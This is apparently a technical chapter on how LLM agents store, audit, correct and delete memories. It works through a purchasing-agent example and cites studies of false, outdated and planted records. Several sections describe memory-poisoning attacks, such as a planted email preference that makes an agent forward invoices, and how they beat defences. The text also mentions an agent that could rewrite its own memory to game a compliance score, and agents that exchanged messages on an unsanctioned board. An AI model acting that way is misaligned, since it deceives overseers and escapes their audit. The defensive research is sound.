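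The decoder also turns many different sets of vectors into nearly the same text. When Zhang, Li and colleagues added random noise to the stored vectors, reconstruction stayed stable up to a fairly high noise level (a standard deviation of 0.8). This stability is useful if storage is imperfect, but the test measured only the decoder's output. The agent's model reads the vectors in a different way, so it could treat one set as a firm rule and another as a mild preference even though both decode to record B.

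Training could make such differences more likely. NextMem's encoder is trained only on reconstruction, which doesn't specifically reward adding anything. Memorilla's module in the text games was trained on whether the agent won, and ElasticMem is also trained on task rewards. Both kinds of training favour whatever helps the agent succeed, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the source text. A decoder added later might return a sensible sentence but miss the information that improved the score. None of these experiments shows that this has happened, but a reconstruction score couldn't detect it.

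### Removing a learned record

If the company stores each record as a separate set of vectors, it can delete a record by removing its vectors, and the model can then no longer read it. Fallahpour and colleagues point out that a company can delete a user's embeddings from Memorilla without retraining the model. But if developers had also trained the memory module on that user's conversations, its weights could still reflect them after the deletion.

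Cartridges at Scale offers a rough test of such removal. When Hardalov and colleagues loaded random subsets of the 20 patients' cartridges, accuracy was 78% to 87% on questions about patients whose cartridges were present and 27% to 31% on questions about the other patients. With no patient records, the model scored 37.5%. The cartridges were trained together, so one patient's details could have leaked into another's cartridge. There is no sign of that in the answers, though multiple-choice questions could miss smaller traces.

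Deletion is harder when records share weights, as the toy memory from the earlier table shows. Learning record A changed the weights by (1, 0). Subtracting that from the final weights gives (−0.96, −1.28), but a memory that had learned only record B would have weights of (−0.6, −0.8). The two differ because the change for B included a correction for A's effect on the weights. Subtracting A's change therefore also distorts B, and the output for safety equipment becomes −1.6 instead of −1. To remove A cleanly, the program would have to restore the weights from before 3 March and learn B again, so it would need to have saved both the old weights and the log.

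Retraining a large model without the unwanted record is usually too expensive, so unlearning methods try to get a similar result by adjusting the trained weights. Typically they train the model to stop producing the unwanted content while also training it on other material to preserve the rest of its knowledge. Methods for editing single facts also have to avoid damaging other knowledge. APP, a method Hu and colleagues describe, adds several training objectives to disturb neighbouring facts as little as possible.

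Asking the model about the deleted content is the usual way to check unlearning, but it provides weak evidence. In the toy memory, record A still affects the output for chairs after both records, which is 0.04 rather than the −0.6 that a memory that had never learned A would give. A tester who asked only about chairs might conclude that A was gone, because a blank memory gives almost the same output. A language model can also stop stating a fact while its weights still hold it, and further training on related text may bring it back. A stronger check would compare the model with one that never saw the record, using questions about both the deleted content and its neighbours, and would also try to recover the content through probes and further training. Few companies that run a purchasing agent could afford to train the comparison model.

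Some designs would move memories from a removable store into the model's weights. Dorovatas and colleagues propose that an agent keep new experience in a separate long-term memory and occasionally train the main model on it, so that the model improves without having to look everything up. If the purchasing agent's model were trained on record C, it might still favour the cheapest supplier after the user deleted C from the store.

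## False, outdated and planted records

Record C is wrong because the agent left out the safety rule when it wrote the summary. A record can also become wrong later, as when a supplier loses its safety certificate but the store still lists it as certified. An outsider may also plant a false record by wording an email or a catalogue so that the agent saves a preference the user never expressed. In all three cases, the model receives ordinary text and may have no way to tell that it is wrong. The cause still matters to whoever protects the store, because a check that stops one of these problems can miss the others or make them worse.

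### Mistakes the agent copies from itself

An agent that consults saved records of its past tasks tends to repeat what it did before. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three agents, running mostly on GPT-4o mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. After each task, the program could save the request and the agent's output. For a new task, it retrieved one to four saved records with similar requests and gave them to the model as worked examples.

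The researchers measured how similar each new request was to the retrieved one, and how similar the new output was to the stored output. For code, they used a plagiarism detector. The two measures rose together in all three agents, which the researchers call "experience following". Their graphs plot running averages over long sequences of tasks, so they are better evidence of the trend than of how closely any single output copies an old one.

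Copying helps if the old output was correct. To see what happens when some outputs are wrong, Xiong and colleagues started each agent with 100 or 180 records and compared four rules for adding more. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| What the program saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
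| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every task led to worse results than saving nothing, and the difference was clear for two of the agents. When a wrong output enters the store, the agent copies it in a similar task, and the program saves the copy too. In the driving test, the researchers compared each agent with a version whose retrieved examples always contained the correct path. The gap widened over time when the program saved everything or relied on a language model's approval, and narrowed when it used the known answers to decide what to save. Using the known answers stands in for having a person check every task carefully, which few companies could afford.

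The effect of deleting records also depended on the judge. One rule removed a record once the agent had used it several times with poor results on average. When results were checked against known answers, the rule raised success on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, the rule lowered success from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model rated good work as bad and useful records were deleted.

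Another rule deleted records that the program had rarely retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. This shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. It would be a bad rule for the purchasing agent, though, because it could delete a rarely needed record like B, and losing that record would barely change average accuracy.

On 2 April, the purchasing agent might follow record C, buy uncertified helmets and save the order. The order would have gone through at the lowest price, so a language model asked to judge it could easily approve it. When the user wants safety gloves in June, the helmet order will probably be among the most similar past tasks, giving the agent an example of buying safety equipment from an uncertified supplier.

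### How a false record takes over

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced this loop to a single fact so they could trace every error. They invented a company and a financial figure for it, then made a false version by changing one digit. The store began with ten records, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the program picked eight records at random, asked the model for the figure and added its answer to the store. It never deleted a record or warned the model about errors.

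The false figure took over in 173 of the 220 runs, which were split evenly among five models. In 39 runs, the model gradually filled the store with the true figure, and only 8 runs ended in between. On average, 79% of the final records were false, but only 18 runs finished within ten percentage points of that average.

Very small differences could separate the two outcomes. In each of two runs with Gemma 3 27B, seven of the eight records the model saw at the first step were false. In the run where it gave the true figure anyway, 7% of the stored records were false at the end, compared with 99% in the run where it repeated the false figure.

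Simple arithmetic describes one step. Suppose the store holds n records, a share f of them is false, and the model gives a false answer with probability g. Its next answer changes f on average by

(g − f) / (n + 1)

So the store tends to get worse when the model repeats the falsehood at a higher rate than it appears in the records. By this measure, four of the five models should have drifted towards the truth from the starting mix of records, yet the false figure prevailed in most of their runs. Chen and colleagues can't fully explain this.

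The researchers planted the false records themselves, and starting with nine false records in ten is a severe test. But when they gave one model a store with only one false record in ten, the false figure still took over in half of the runs. More capable models were no safer in a further test, where the false figure took over in 85% of runs overall and in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Real agents rarely pick records at random. In tests with two models, replacing random selection with embedding search cut takeovers from 53% to 3% when one record in ten was false, but raised them from 93% to 100% when nine in ten were. The search kept returning the same eight records, so it entrenched whichever answer was more common in the store at the start. Better search wouldn't have found the truth, because the true and false records differ only in the figure, which the question doesn't contain.

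A model's own knowledge gives it some protection against false records. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 real facts about capitals. When every retrieved record was false, the models repeated the error 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. For the invented company, they repeated the error every time. A user's purchasing rules are like the invented company, because the model knows nothing about them except what the store contains.

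Checking answers early helped more than checking them late. The researchers replaced 15 of the 150 answers with the true figure. The false figure took over in 20% of runs when the true answers came first, 33% when they were spread evenly and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% when no answers were replaced. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a test with 220 runs per schedule. This is a reason for a company with limited review time to check a new agent's first records most carefully.

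### Records that were once true

Suppose the agent stores the note "Northgate is a certified supplier", which is true until Northgate loses its certificate in May. In June the program retrieves the note for a glove order because it closely matches the request, and the agent buys from a supplier that the user's rule excludes.

Outdated records can make an agent do worse than it would with no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated agent that had to choose the right tool for recurring tasks. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases. In one phase, the tool that had worked before stopped working and another took its place, but the agent wasn't told. During that phase, an agent without memory succeeded in 31% of tasks, while one that kept every record succeeded in 21%.

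The agent without memory had to guess, and was sometimes right. The agent with memory found a record of past success that matched the task and followed it. More generally, let p be the probability that the program retrieves an outdated record and h the probability that the agent then follows it. Let b be the benefit, as a gain in the success rate, of the other records that still hold. Memory does more harm than good when

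p × h > b

A program that replaced old records with newer ones also scored 21%, because it stored only successes. The agent kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it never produced a success that could replace the old record. The strict rule that worked best for Xiong and colleagues, which is to store only correct work, has this drawback. It lets fewer mistakes accumulate, but the store may never record that something has stopped working.

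TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, also counts failures. It gives each record a key, which identifies what the record is about, and a value, which is what the record claims. It then estimates the record's reliability from the number of later results that support it (s) and the number that conflict with it (c):

reliability = (s + 1) / (s + c + 2)

TEPA retires a record if its reliability falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or if it has at least three recent results and fewer than 34% of them were successes. A record with eight successes and no failures has a reliability of 0.9 and would need 21 failures to fall below 0.3, so the check on recent results usually has to trigger retirement. Retired records move to an archive that people can read but the agent's ordinary search can't reach.

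With this system, the agent succeeded in 95% of tasks after the change, and most of its errors came in the first few tasks, before it had encountered enough failures. Without retirement, its success rate fell back to 21%. A few failures matter little in a simulation, but for the purchasing agent they could mean several deliveries of uncertified gloves, and the system would count them only if somebody noticed and reported them. Checking a safety certificate against an outside register before each order would be better.

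Simpler methods are enough when someone states the change outright. On questions about facts that were later updated, TEPA and a store that kept only the newest value both scored 89%, while a store that kept everything scored 58%. In a test of changing user preferences, an agent that kept everything scored 14% after the preferences reversed, while one with no memory scored 84%. A version of TEPA that tests records before using them scored 87% after the reversal, but it did no better than no memory over the whole test, so retiring records removed the harm without making the store useful.

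The tests with tools and preferences used fixed rules in place of a language model and gave the program error-free keys. When 20% of the keys were wrong, TEPA's success rate after the reversal fell from 95% to 78%. The method also failed on questions that combine several facts, where it scored 4%. On very long histories it scored zero, while keeping everything scored 35%.

Choosing keys would be hard for the purchasing agent. If records B and C shared a key, the newer, false record would count against the safety rule, as with Cloudflare's topics. If they had separate keys, such as "safety equipment" and "all purchases", the program wouldn't detect that the records conflict. Models are also poor at spotting outdated memories themselves. The best models scored only about 55% on STALE, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues cite.

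### Planted records

Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store a record that serves someone else's purpose. It extends prompt injection, in which a model reads instructions in a web page, email or tool result and follows them as if the user had given them. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that contains a false statement that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

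The first well-known demonstrations were AgentPoison in 2024, which corrupted an agent's memory or knowledge base, and MINJA in 2025, which needed only ordinary requests to the agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes earlier attacks for assuming access to the store, or to the agent through the user's own account. Another early attack, Zombie Agents, used web pages but worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. A program could prevent this by removing duplicates.

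Yang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can only add text to one tool result, once. Their benchmark has 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each with up to 60 sessions, not counting any earlier chat history. It separately tracks whether the planted content enters the store, whether the program later retrieves it and whether the agent acts on it. All five memory systems they tested, including Mem0, A-MEM and Letta, were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the planted text to a particular system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%, so a test with one fixed text can make a system look safer than it is.

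The benchmark also distinguishes the planted record from any new ones the agent writes under its influence. If the agent forwards an invoice and saves a note that it did so, the store then holds a second record of the false preference, in the agent's own words. The false preference then spreads the way an honest mistake does, and deleting the original record no longer removes it.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, measured what happens once a planted instruction is in the store. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two common agent frameworks and 36 real tools from each framework. Each tool had a safe and a risky version. The agent then received a harmless task in a new session, with no earlier conversation.

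| What the planted instruction changed | Success with the planted record | Success with no memory or harmless memories |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool the agent chose | 97% to 100% | 0% |
| The order of required steps | 53% to 69% | 0% |
| The agent's choice again after the user corrected it | 100% | 0% |

The ranges cover all six combinations of model and framework. The order of steps matters because an agent that uses only permitted tools can still do damage, for example by transferring money before the required audit. The user's corrections didn't last because the planted record remained in the store. The attacker in these tests could talk to the agent, which is realistic for a customer service agent that strangers use but less so for a purchasing agent that serves one company. The rates also don't measure how often an attacker would succeed in planting the record in a well-run system.

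Ordinary performance tests may not reveal planted records. The agents in *MemPoison* (2026) remained accurate on clean tasks while planted records consistently pushed other answers towards the attacker's target. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories eagerly, which helps agents with long tasks, also gives attackers more openings. A company can reduce the risk by having the agent remember less, but it would lose some of the benefit of memory. Attackers can also use malicious skills, which people install from public collections.

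### What the defences cost and miss

**Source labels** record whether a statement came from the user, a supplier's email, a web page or the agent itself. They take little storage and would help with the planted invoice preference, since a program could refuse to treat anything from an incoming email as the user's wish. But the program has to keep the labels when it condenses records. If a summary combines the user's words with a supplier's, the cautious choice is to give it the less trusted label, and over time most summaries would carry that label.

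Labels also can't show when a trusted source has made a mistake. When Chen and colleagues labeled each record with its source, the labels helped only if they correlated with the truth. The label "written by the agent" would be accurate for record C, but many of the agent's correct summaries would have the same label.

**Admission checks** determine whether an agent saves a record. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, strict checks worked well against mistakes but needed access to the right answers. A check designed to select useful records may even favour a planted one. For example, a false preference copied word for word from an email could score well under A-MAC's formula. *When Agents Remember Too Much* notes that A-MAC doesn't address poisoning.

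Even a check designed for security examines each record alone, when it is written. *MemPoison* found that admission checks mainly stopped records that were harmful by themselves, and did much less against records that became harmful only in combination or only when a later request triggered them. Defences at retrieval stopped some of the harmful combinations. Cleaning the text or having a model judge it lowered the overall rate of successful attacks but did not stop them all. No type of defence worked at every stage.

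**Cross-checking** compares a record with others before the agent saves or uses it. A-MemGuard, a defence that Xu and colleagues describe, looks for inconsistencies while the agent runs and keeps lessons from past errors in a separate memory. The comparisons take extra computation and rely on most of the store being correct. Chen and colleagues tested a check that admitted an answer only if it agreed with the majority. It did no harm when the store started mostly true. When the store started mostly false, the check admitted the falsehood and rejected corrections, and every model ended with a store about 99% false. Such a check could also reject Record B, because it is a single exception among many records of cheap purchases.

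**Separating data from instructions** means that the agent may use a stored email as evidence of what a supplier wrote, but may not follow instructions in it. MemGuard, a 2026 system distinct from A-MemGuard, separates memories by function in both storage and retrieval, according to Chen and colleagues. This addresses the cause of many attacks, but a person or program has to sort the records correctly. If a program filed record B only as data, for instance, the agent would no longer treat its safety rule as binding. A false fact can also do damage without containing an instruction. For example, the agent would buy from Northgate because of a false record that "Northgate is a certified supplier."

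These defences still leave considerable risk. Xu and colleagues tried safeguards like those in production systems, and more than half of the trials still showed deviation rates above 85%. A check on the action itself can catch what these defences miss. An ordering script that refuses uncertified suppliers would block the helmets whether the agent misremembered the rule, relied on an expired certificate or believed a planted record, provided the list of certified suppliers is up to date and the agent can't edit it.

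## Tracing, correcting and deleting stored memories

Suppose nothing checked the purchasing agent's orders, and a box of twelve uncertified helmets arrives at the company. Someone has to find out why the agent bought them, correct the memory store, and repair any other effects of the mistake. Reading the store is a poor way to start, because you can't tell from records A, B and C which of them the agent read on 2 April.

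### What an auditor needs

For each record, an auditor needs to know where the content came from, who or what wrote it and when, how it changed on the way, and what the agent may use it for. For each step of the task, the auditor also needs a log of the records that the program placed in the context window. The details for two of the purchasing agent's records might look like this:

| | Record B | Record C |
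|---|---|---|
| Source | The user's message of 10 March | Records A and B |
| Author | The program's extraction step | The agent |
| Written | 10 March | 1 April |
| Transformation | One message reworded | Two records condensed into one |
| Permitted use | Binding rule for safety equipment | Suggestion for furniture |

A program that checked the last row before each purchase would have kept record C out of the helmet order.

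*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the program around the model write a log entry whenever information moves between the context window, the store and the outside world. The program does the logging because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. When the program summarizes records, its entry lists the sources, how much authority the summary carries, and which older records the summary replaces. The company also has to keep the original conversation for as long as any memory drawn from it exists, because otherwise the memory can't be traced back to its source.

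Existing logs often lack this information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agents' logs and found that they rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. On a benchmark of failures in groups of cooperating agents, the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases.

Experts disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave reasoning out of their logging system. They object that it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. A trace that mentioned the user's preference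 for cheap suppliers would give the auditor a useful lead, but it could also mislead the auditor because the model writes it.

An auditor has to separate what influenced the order from what justified it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, points out that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. Record C may well have caused the helmet order, but neither of its sources supports buying uncertified helmets. The auditor can see from the log that C reached the model, but needs an experiment to show that C changed the decision.

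### Six properties and five rules

Ding and colleagues describe each item in a store by six properties. The table turns them into questions and answers them for record C.

| Property | Question | Record C |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits the record to influence an action? | Nothing; the user never approved it |
| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and times does it cover? | Its wording covers every purchase |
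| Mutability | Can anyone revise, replace or lock it? | The agent can overwrite it |
| Provenance | Which source, time and changes produced it? | The agent condensed A and B on 1 April |
| Recoverability | Can people undo what followed from it? | Only if a log links the order to it |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | A preference that the agent treated as an instruction |

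They also give five rules for handling stored information:

1. A record may influence an action only while a current permission covers it. The permission can shrink over time but must not quietly grow back.
2. Changing or combining records may narrow what they apply to, but must not quietly widen it.
3. Deleting a record must also reach its summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and other derived copies.
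4. A condensed record must keep enough of its history for people to check it, attribute it and revise it.
5. Every action must keep a link to the records that justified it, so that people can find the decisions a bad record affected.

An agent that forgets everything after each task automatically follows all five rules. The purchasing agent broke the second rule on 1 April, when it generalized from one purchase of chairs to a preference about all purchases.

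Errors like this seem to be common. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests of "authority collapse". This happens when consolidation keeps a claim but drops the limits its source placed on its use, and it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. But a model has to predict that label when it writes the record, so one that misread the user on 10 March could attach the wrong label.

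Researchers have studied these rules much less than storage and search. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the stages of the memory cycle they deal with. Retrieval appears in 269 and writing in 200, but audit appears in only 88, deletion in 66 and rollback in 27. Authority is the least studied of the six properties, with 72 works. The collection isn't exhaustive, but it probably overrepresents work on these topics, because many of the searches looked specifically for permissions, deletion and rollback.

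The figure of 27 is also generous because it combines restoring a stored fact, undoing a half-finished series of steps, and reversing an effect on the outside world. The last is the hardest and rarest. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery from a corrupted store succeeded or what resources it required.

Most benchmarks grade an agent's answers, so they can't measure how well it follows the five rules. Ding and colleagues propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, which instead scores how an agent changes and repairs what it has stored, using snapshots of the store and a stream of events. But current memory software doesn't expose some of the information such a test needs, as their pilot illustrates.

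### Repairing the helmet order

With a proper log, the auditor can work backwards from the helmet order. The entry for 2 April shows that the program gave the model record C before the agent placed the order. Record C points to A and B, and B contains the safety rule. The auditor now knows that the user stated the rule, the program stored it, and the agent left it out when writing a summary.

Suppose the agent also saved the purchase as record D, "Ordered twelve safety helmets from the cheapest supplier". The company could respond in several ways:

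| What the company deletes | What remains | What happens at the next order for safety equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Record A only | B, C and D | C still favours the cheapest supplier, and its pointer to A leads nowhere |
| Record C only | A, B and D | D still gives the agent an example of buying cheap safety equipment |
| Record C and everything derived from it | A and B | The search should find the safety rule |

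Deleting only record A makes the problem slightly worse, because it destroys part of the evidence that explains record C. Deleting only record C removes the false statement, but the agent can still copy record D, which resulted from it.

To complete a deletion, the program follows the pointers forward from the deleted record until it finds no new records. From A, it reaches C and then D. But C also draws on B, so deleting C could lose information from B. Ding and colleagues describe a design that first withdraws every derived record, then republishes only those it can validate. For the purchasing agent, this could mean rebuilding C from B alone, perhaps as "User requires certified suppliers for safety equipment".

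Even after a complete deletion, the agent could write the same bad summary on 1 May, because records A and B are still in the store. It would be safer to replace C with a correct summary that includes the exception for safety equipment, and to mark record B as a rule that later summaries must keep.

Following the pointers also works only if the program recorded the right ones. In the simulated town described earlier, the model read 100 records before writing its general statements, and it cited the records it had used. If the program lists all 100 as sources, deleting almost any record will affect almost every statement. If it lists only the cited ones, it may miss a record that influenced a statement but wasn't cited. Partial records of origin aren't much use either. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a system had to record 75% to 90% of the links between data and their sources before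 it could block the leaks the researchers measured.

Some methods described as forgetting only make a record harder to find. Ding and colleagues mention systems that lower the rank of old memories over time. This doesn't satisfy a deletion request, because the right query can still retrieve the record. Removing record C would be harder if the company had trained it into a model's weights, because that would require unlearning.

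The company still has to send the helmets back and order certified ones, because changing the memory store does not undo the purchase. The link between the order and record C helps the company find any other purchases that need to be returned and replaced.

### Tamper-evident logs

Tracing, correcting and deleting stored memories all depend on a log that nobody has altered. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that malicious skills or tools can overwrite. A skill that steered purchases towards one supplier could also remove the log entries that recorded this.

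A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. Each entry in the log includes the code of the entry before it:

codeᵢ = H(entryᵢ, codeᵢ₋₁)

In a toy version, each entry's code is three times the previous code plus the number of words in the entry, and the starting code is zero. Suppose someone deletes the words "whatever the price" from record B.

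| Log entry | Words | Original code | Code after the change to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of record A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Text of record B | 13, then 10 | 37 | 34 |
| Text of record C | 5 | 116 | 107 |
| "Read record C and ordered twelve helmets" | 7 | 355 | 328 |

The entry for record C contains the number 37, but the shortened record B now gives 34. To hide the change, the intruder has to rewrite every later entry, which changes the last code from 355 to 328. Anyone outside the company who kept 355 can see that the log has changed.

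Counting words is a poor hash function because replacing "certified" with "cheapest" would not change any of the codes. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, each entry covers one action and records what the model proposed, which rules the program checked, who approved the action, what actually ran and what changed as a result. It also records the information the agent had retrieved, the versions of its software and skills, and any other agent that delegated the task. The system groups the entries into batches of 100, computes one code for each batch, and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls.

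They tested the design by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's code. Adding the group codes caught every edit and deletion. Only the published codes exposed a forked log, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions and shows them to different auditors.

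The full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, and the researchers estimate that publishing codes for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain. Labelled fields also made the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, searching the text of an ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while searching the labelled fields returned only the relevant entry. However, the ordinary log was a weak comparison, and almost all the tests used simulated activity. The researchers used real data, 38 events from five coding tasks, only to check speed and storage.

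A small company probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits. Publishing the codes is useful when two organisations disagree about what an agent did and never agreed on a neutral party to keep the record. If the company and its supplier trust the same auditor, they could send that auditor the latest code every day.

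These methods protect entries only after the system has written them. An intruder who controls the whole machine can add false entries from then on, and the chain will accept them.

### Rolling back a store

When many records may be wrong, restoring an earlier version of the store can be easier than tracing each one. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo et al., 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the whole memory store every time the agent writes to it, along with a short description of the change. The user can then ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier point, such as before the agent decided that price always comes first. The system searches the descriptions by keyword and by embedding, combines the two rankings, and has a separate model reorder the best candidates. It restores the top-ranked snapshot, and the agent can read only that version from then on.

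Su and colleagues tested this on long conversations from LoCoMo. The agent processed the whole conversation, received a rollback request, and then had to answer questions as though the later part had never happened. They used three models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each. ChronoMem's answers scored 31% to 39% for word overlap with the correct answer (F1). Searching the history without restoring anything scored 19% to 29%, and telling the model to ignore later information scored less than 3%. Telling the purchasing agent to "forget what you decided on 1 April" therefore probably won't work well if record C is still in the store.

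Identifying the right version was difficult. ChronoMem's first choice was correct for 20.5% of requests, and the correct version was among its first five choices for 38.9%. A wrong choice could be harmful because the system removes all versions later than the one it restores. It would be sensible to show the user several candidates and make a backup before restoring one.

Restoring a whole store also discards good records. On 2 April, going back to 31 March would erase few of the purchasing agent's records, but by June it would erase two months of them, possibly including new safety rules. Su and colleagues note that Google's Vertex AI service keeps a separate history of each memory, so a user can restore one without affecting the rest. However, restoring one memory doesn't by itself correct anything the agent derived from the bad record.

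Snapshots make deletion harder, too. If the user deletes a record, it stays in every earlier snapshot that contained it, and a later rollback could restore it. The company would have to remove it from those snapshots as well.

ChronoMem doesn't try to undo anything outside the store, and an agent that resumes from an earlier point can do new damage outside it. Ding and colleagues warn that the agent may write a slightly different version of a request it has already sent. An outside service may treat this as a new request, so the company could receive another twelve helmets. The program can prevent this by logging completed actions and giving the agent the saved result instead of sending the request again.

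Information can also survive a rollback in the cache of the server that runs the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the program abandoned a series of steps and removed their text from the prompt, but the server kept the cached activations. These activations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all 25.

### DeChant's four principles

DeChant proposes four principles for giving agents episodic memory safely:

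1. People should be able to interpret the memories, either directly or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. The format should let users isolate memories and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit their memories.

Text files easily meet the first three, while memories spread through a model's weights fail at least the third. DeChant wants memories to be detachable so that people can withhold them from an agent, because he sees risks in agents that remember. An agent's history is the easiest information to withhold from it, since an agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its own history exists only where people have stored it.

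The fourth principle is meant to keep the record accurate. Suppose the company rewards the purchasing agent for following its rules and relies on the agent's own memory to count violations. The agent could then improve its score by rewriting the record of the helmet order. DeChant accepts that the system must shape a memory when creating it, but does not want the memory changed afterwards. He admits that this conflicts somewhat with letting users change memories easily.

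The principle also conflicts with systems such as MemGPT, A-MEM and MUSE-Autoskill, which rely on a model to revise its own notes or skills. Applied strictly, it would stop an agent from marking a supplier's certificate as expired. Keeping outdated records does harm, as Zhou and colleagues showed in their tool-choice test. Users could make the corrections themselves, but a busy agent may write far more records than anyone has time to review.

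The principle might not have prevented the helmet order either. The agent wrote record C as a new summary and left A and B untouched, so a ban on altering existing records would have allowed it. DeChant also writes that an agent should not be able to add memories, which would have prevented record C but also every useful summary the agent might write.

One compromise is to keep an unalterable log alongside a working memory that the agent can edit. The program writes the log, including every change to the working memory, and the agent can only read it. Shah and Kathrotia require a similar separation, with the audit log and current approvals in a store that the agent can't modify. Keeping such a log achieves most of what DeChant wants from the fourth principle, since people would still have an accurate account of what the agent did. If the agent rewrote its record of the helmet order, the log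 would contain both the original and the change.

The log doesn't make the agent behave better, because the agent mostly acts on its working memory. It could follow record C for months while the safety rule remained intact in the log. Someone has to compare the log with the working memory, perhaps by rebuilding important summaries from the log and checking them against the stored ones. The company could also lock a few records in the working memory, such as B, and let the agent edit the rest.

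An unalterable log creates another problem when the user has a right to delete something. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each entry and store it separately from the chain, which contains only each entry's code and basic details such as the time and the tool. Destroying the encryption key makes the content unreadable without breaking the chain. The keys for a whole group of entries are generated from one group key, so the company also has to destroy or replace that key, or it could generate the deleted entry's key again. They don't claim that this satisfies privacy law.

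The remaining code can still reveal something about a short record. Someone who suspects that the entry said "User prefers the cheapest supplier" can compute the code for that sentence and check whether it matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for some parts of the log, so that nobody without the secret key can test guesses this way. After the entry's text is deleted, an auditor can prove that the entry existed but can no longer read it, so the company may lose its explanation of the helmet order.

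### Controls for users

Memory Sandbox, a research interface from 2023, was an early attempt to give users control over what an agent remembers. It displayed a conversational agent's memories as objects that users could view, edit, delete and share, and it let them see how a change affected the agent's behaviour. Ding and colleagues point out that the interface didn't check whether an edit left the memories inconsistent, and that deleting an object didn't delete what the system had derived from it.

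Major assistants now offer similar controls. In 2026, Ding and colleagues reviewed the companies' public documentation, which describes what users can do but not how well the controls work internally.

| Assistant | What users can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | View, change and delete saved memories, turn memory off, or use temporary chats | Users have to delete memories, chats, files and data in connected apps separately |
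| Microsoft Copilot | Ask what it remembers, change or remove memories, or turn memory off | An organisation's settings affect which features are available |
| Claude Code | Open and edit the memory files for a user or project | The files only instruct the model, so enforcing a rule takes separate controls on its tools |

These controls would let a user find and delete record C, but they rarely show which records a memory came from, what permission applied when the system saved it, or which outside actions it influenced. A user who deleted C might never learn that it had led to the helmet order, or that record D still existed.

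Users also need to know that a memory exists before they can look for it. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user's explicit authorisation. They also cite interviews from another study, in which users did not fully understand how such memory works and wanted finer control over reviewing, editing, deleting and sorting it.

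### What an audit of the official store misses

A log contains only what passes through the program that writes it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't record actions that bypass it, or messages that agents exchange through other channels. The purchasing agent could leave itself a note in a shared spreadsheet or a comment on an order form, then read it the following week. The note would work as external memory even though nobody had listed the spreadsheet or form as part of the store.

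In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board. An auditor who examined only each agent's official memory could have missed those exchanges.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on secure hardware that can prove to outsiders that nobody has modified the program, though they haven't built this. Such hardware would make the recorder harder to bypass, but wouldn't rule out every other channel. The company can also compare the log with records the agent doesn't control. If a supplier sends an invoice for helmets and the log contains no such order, the auditor knows to look outside the log.

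## Testing whether a stored record caused an action

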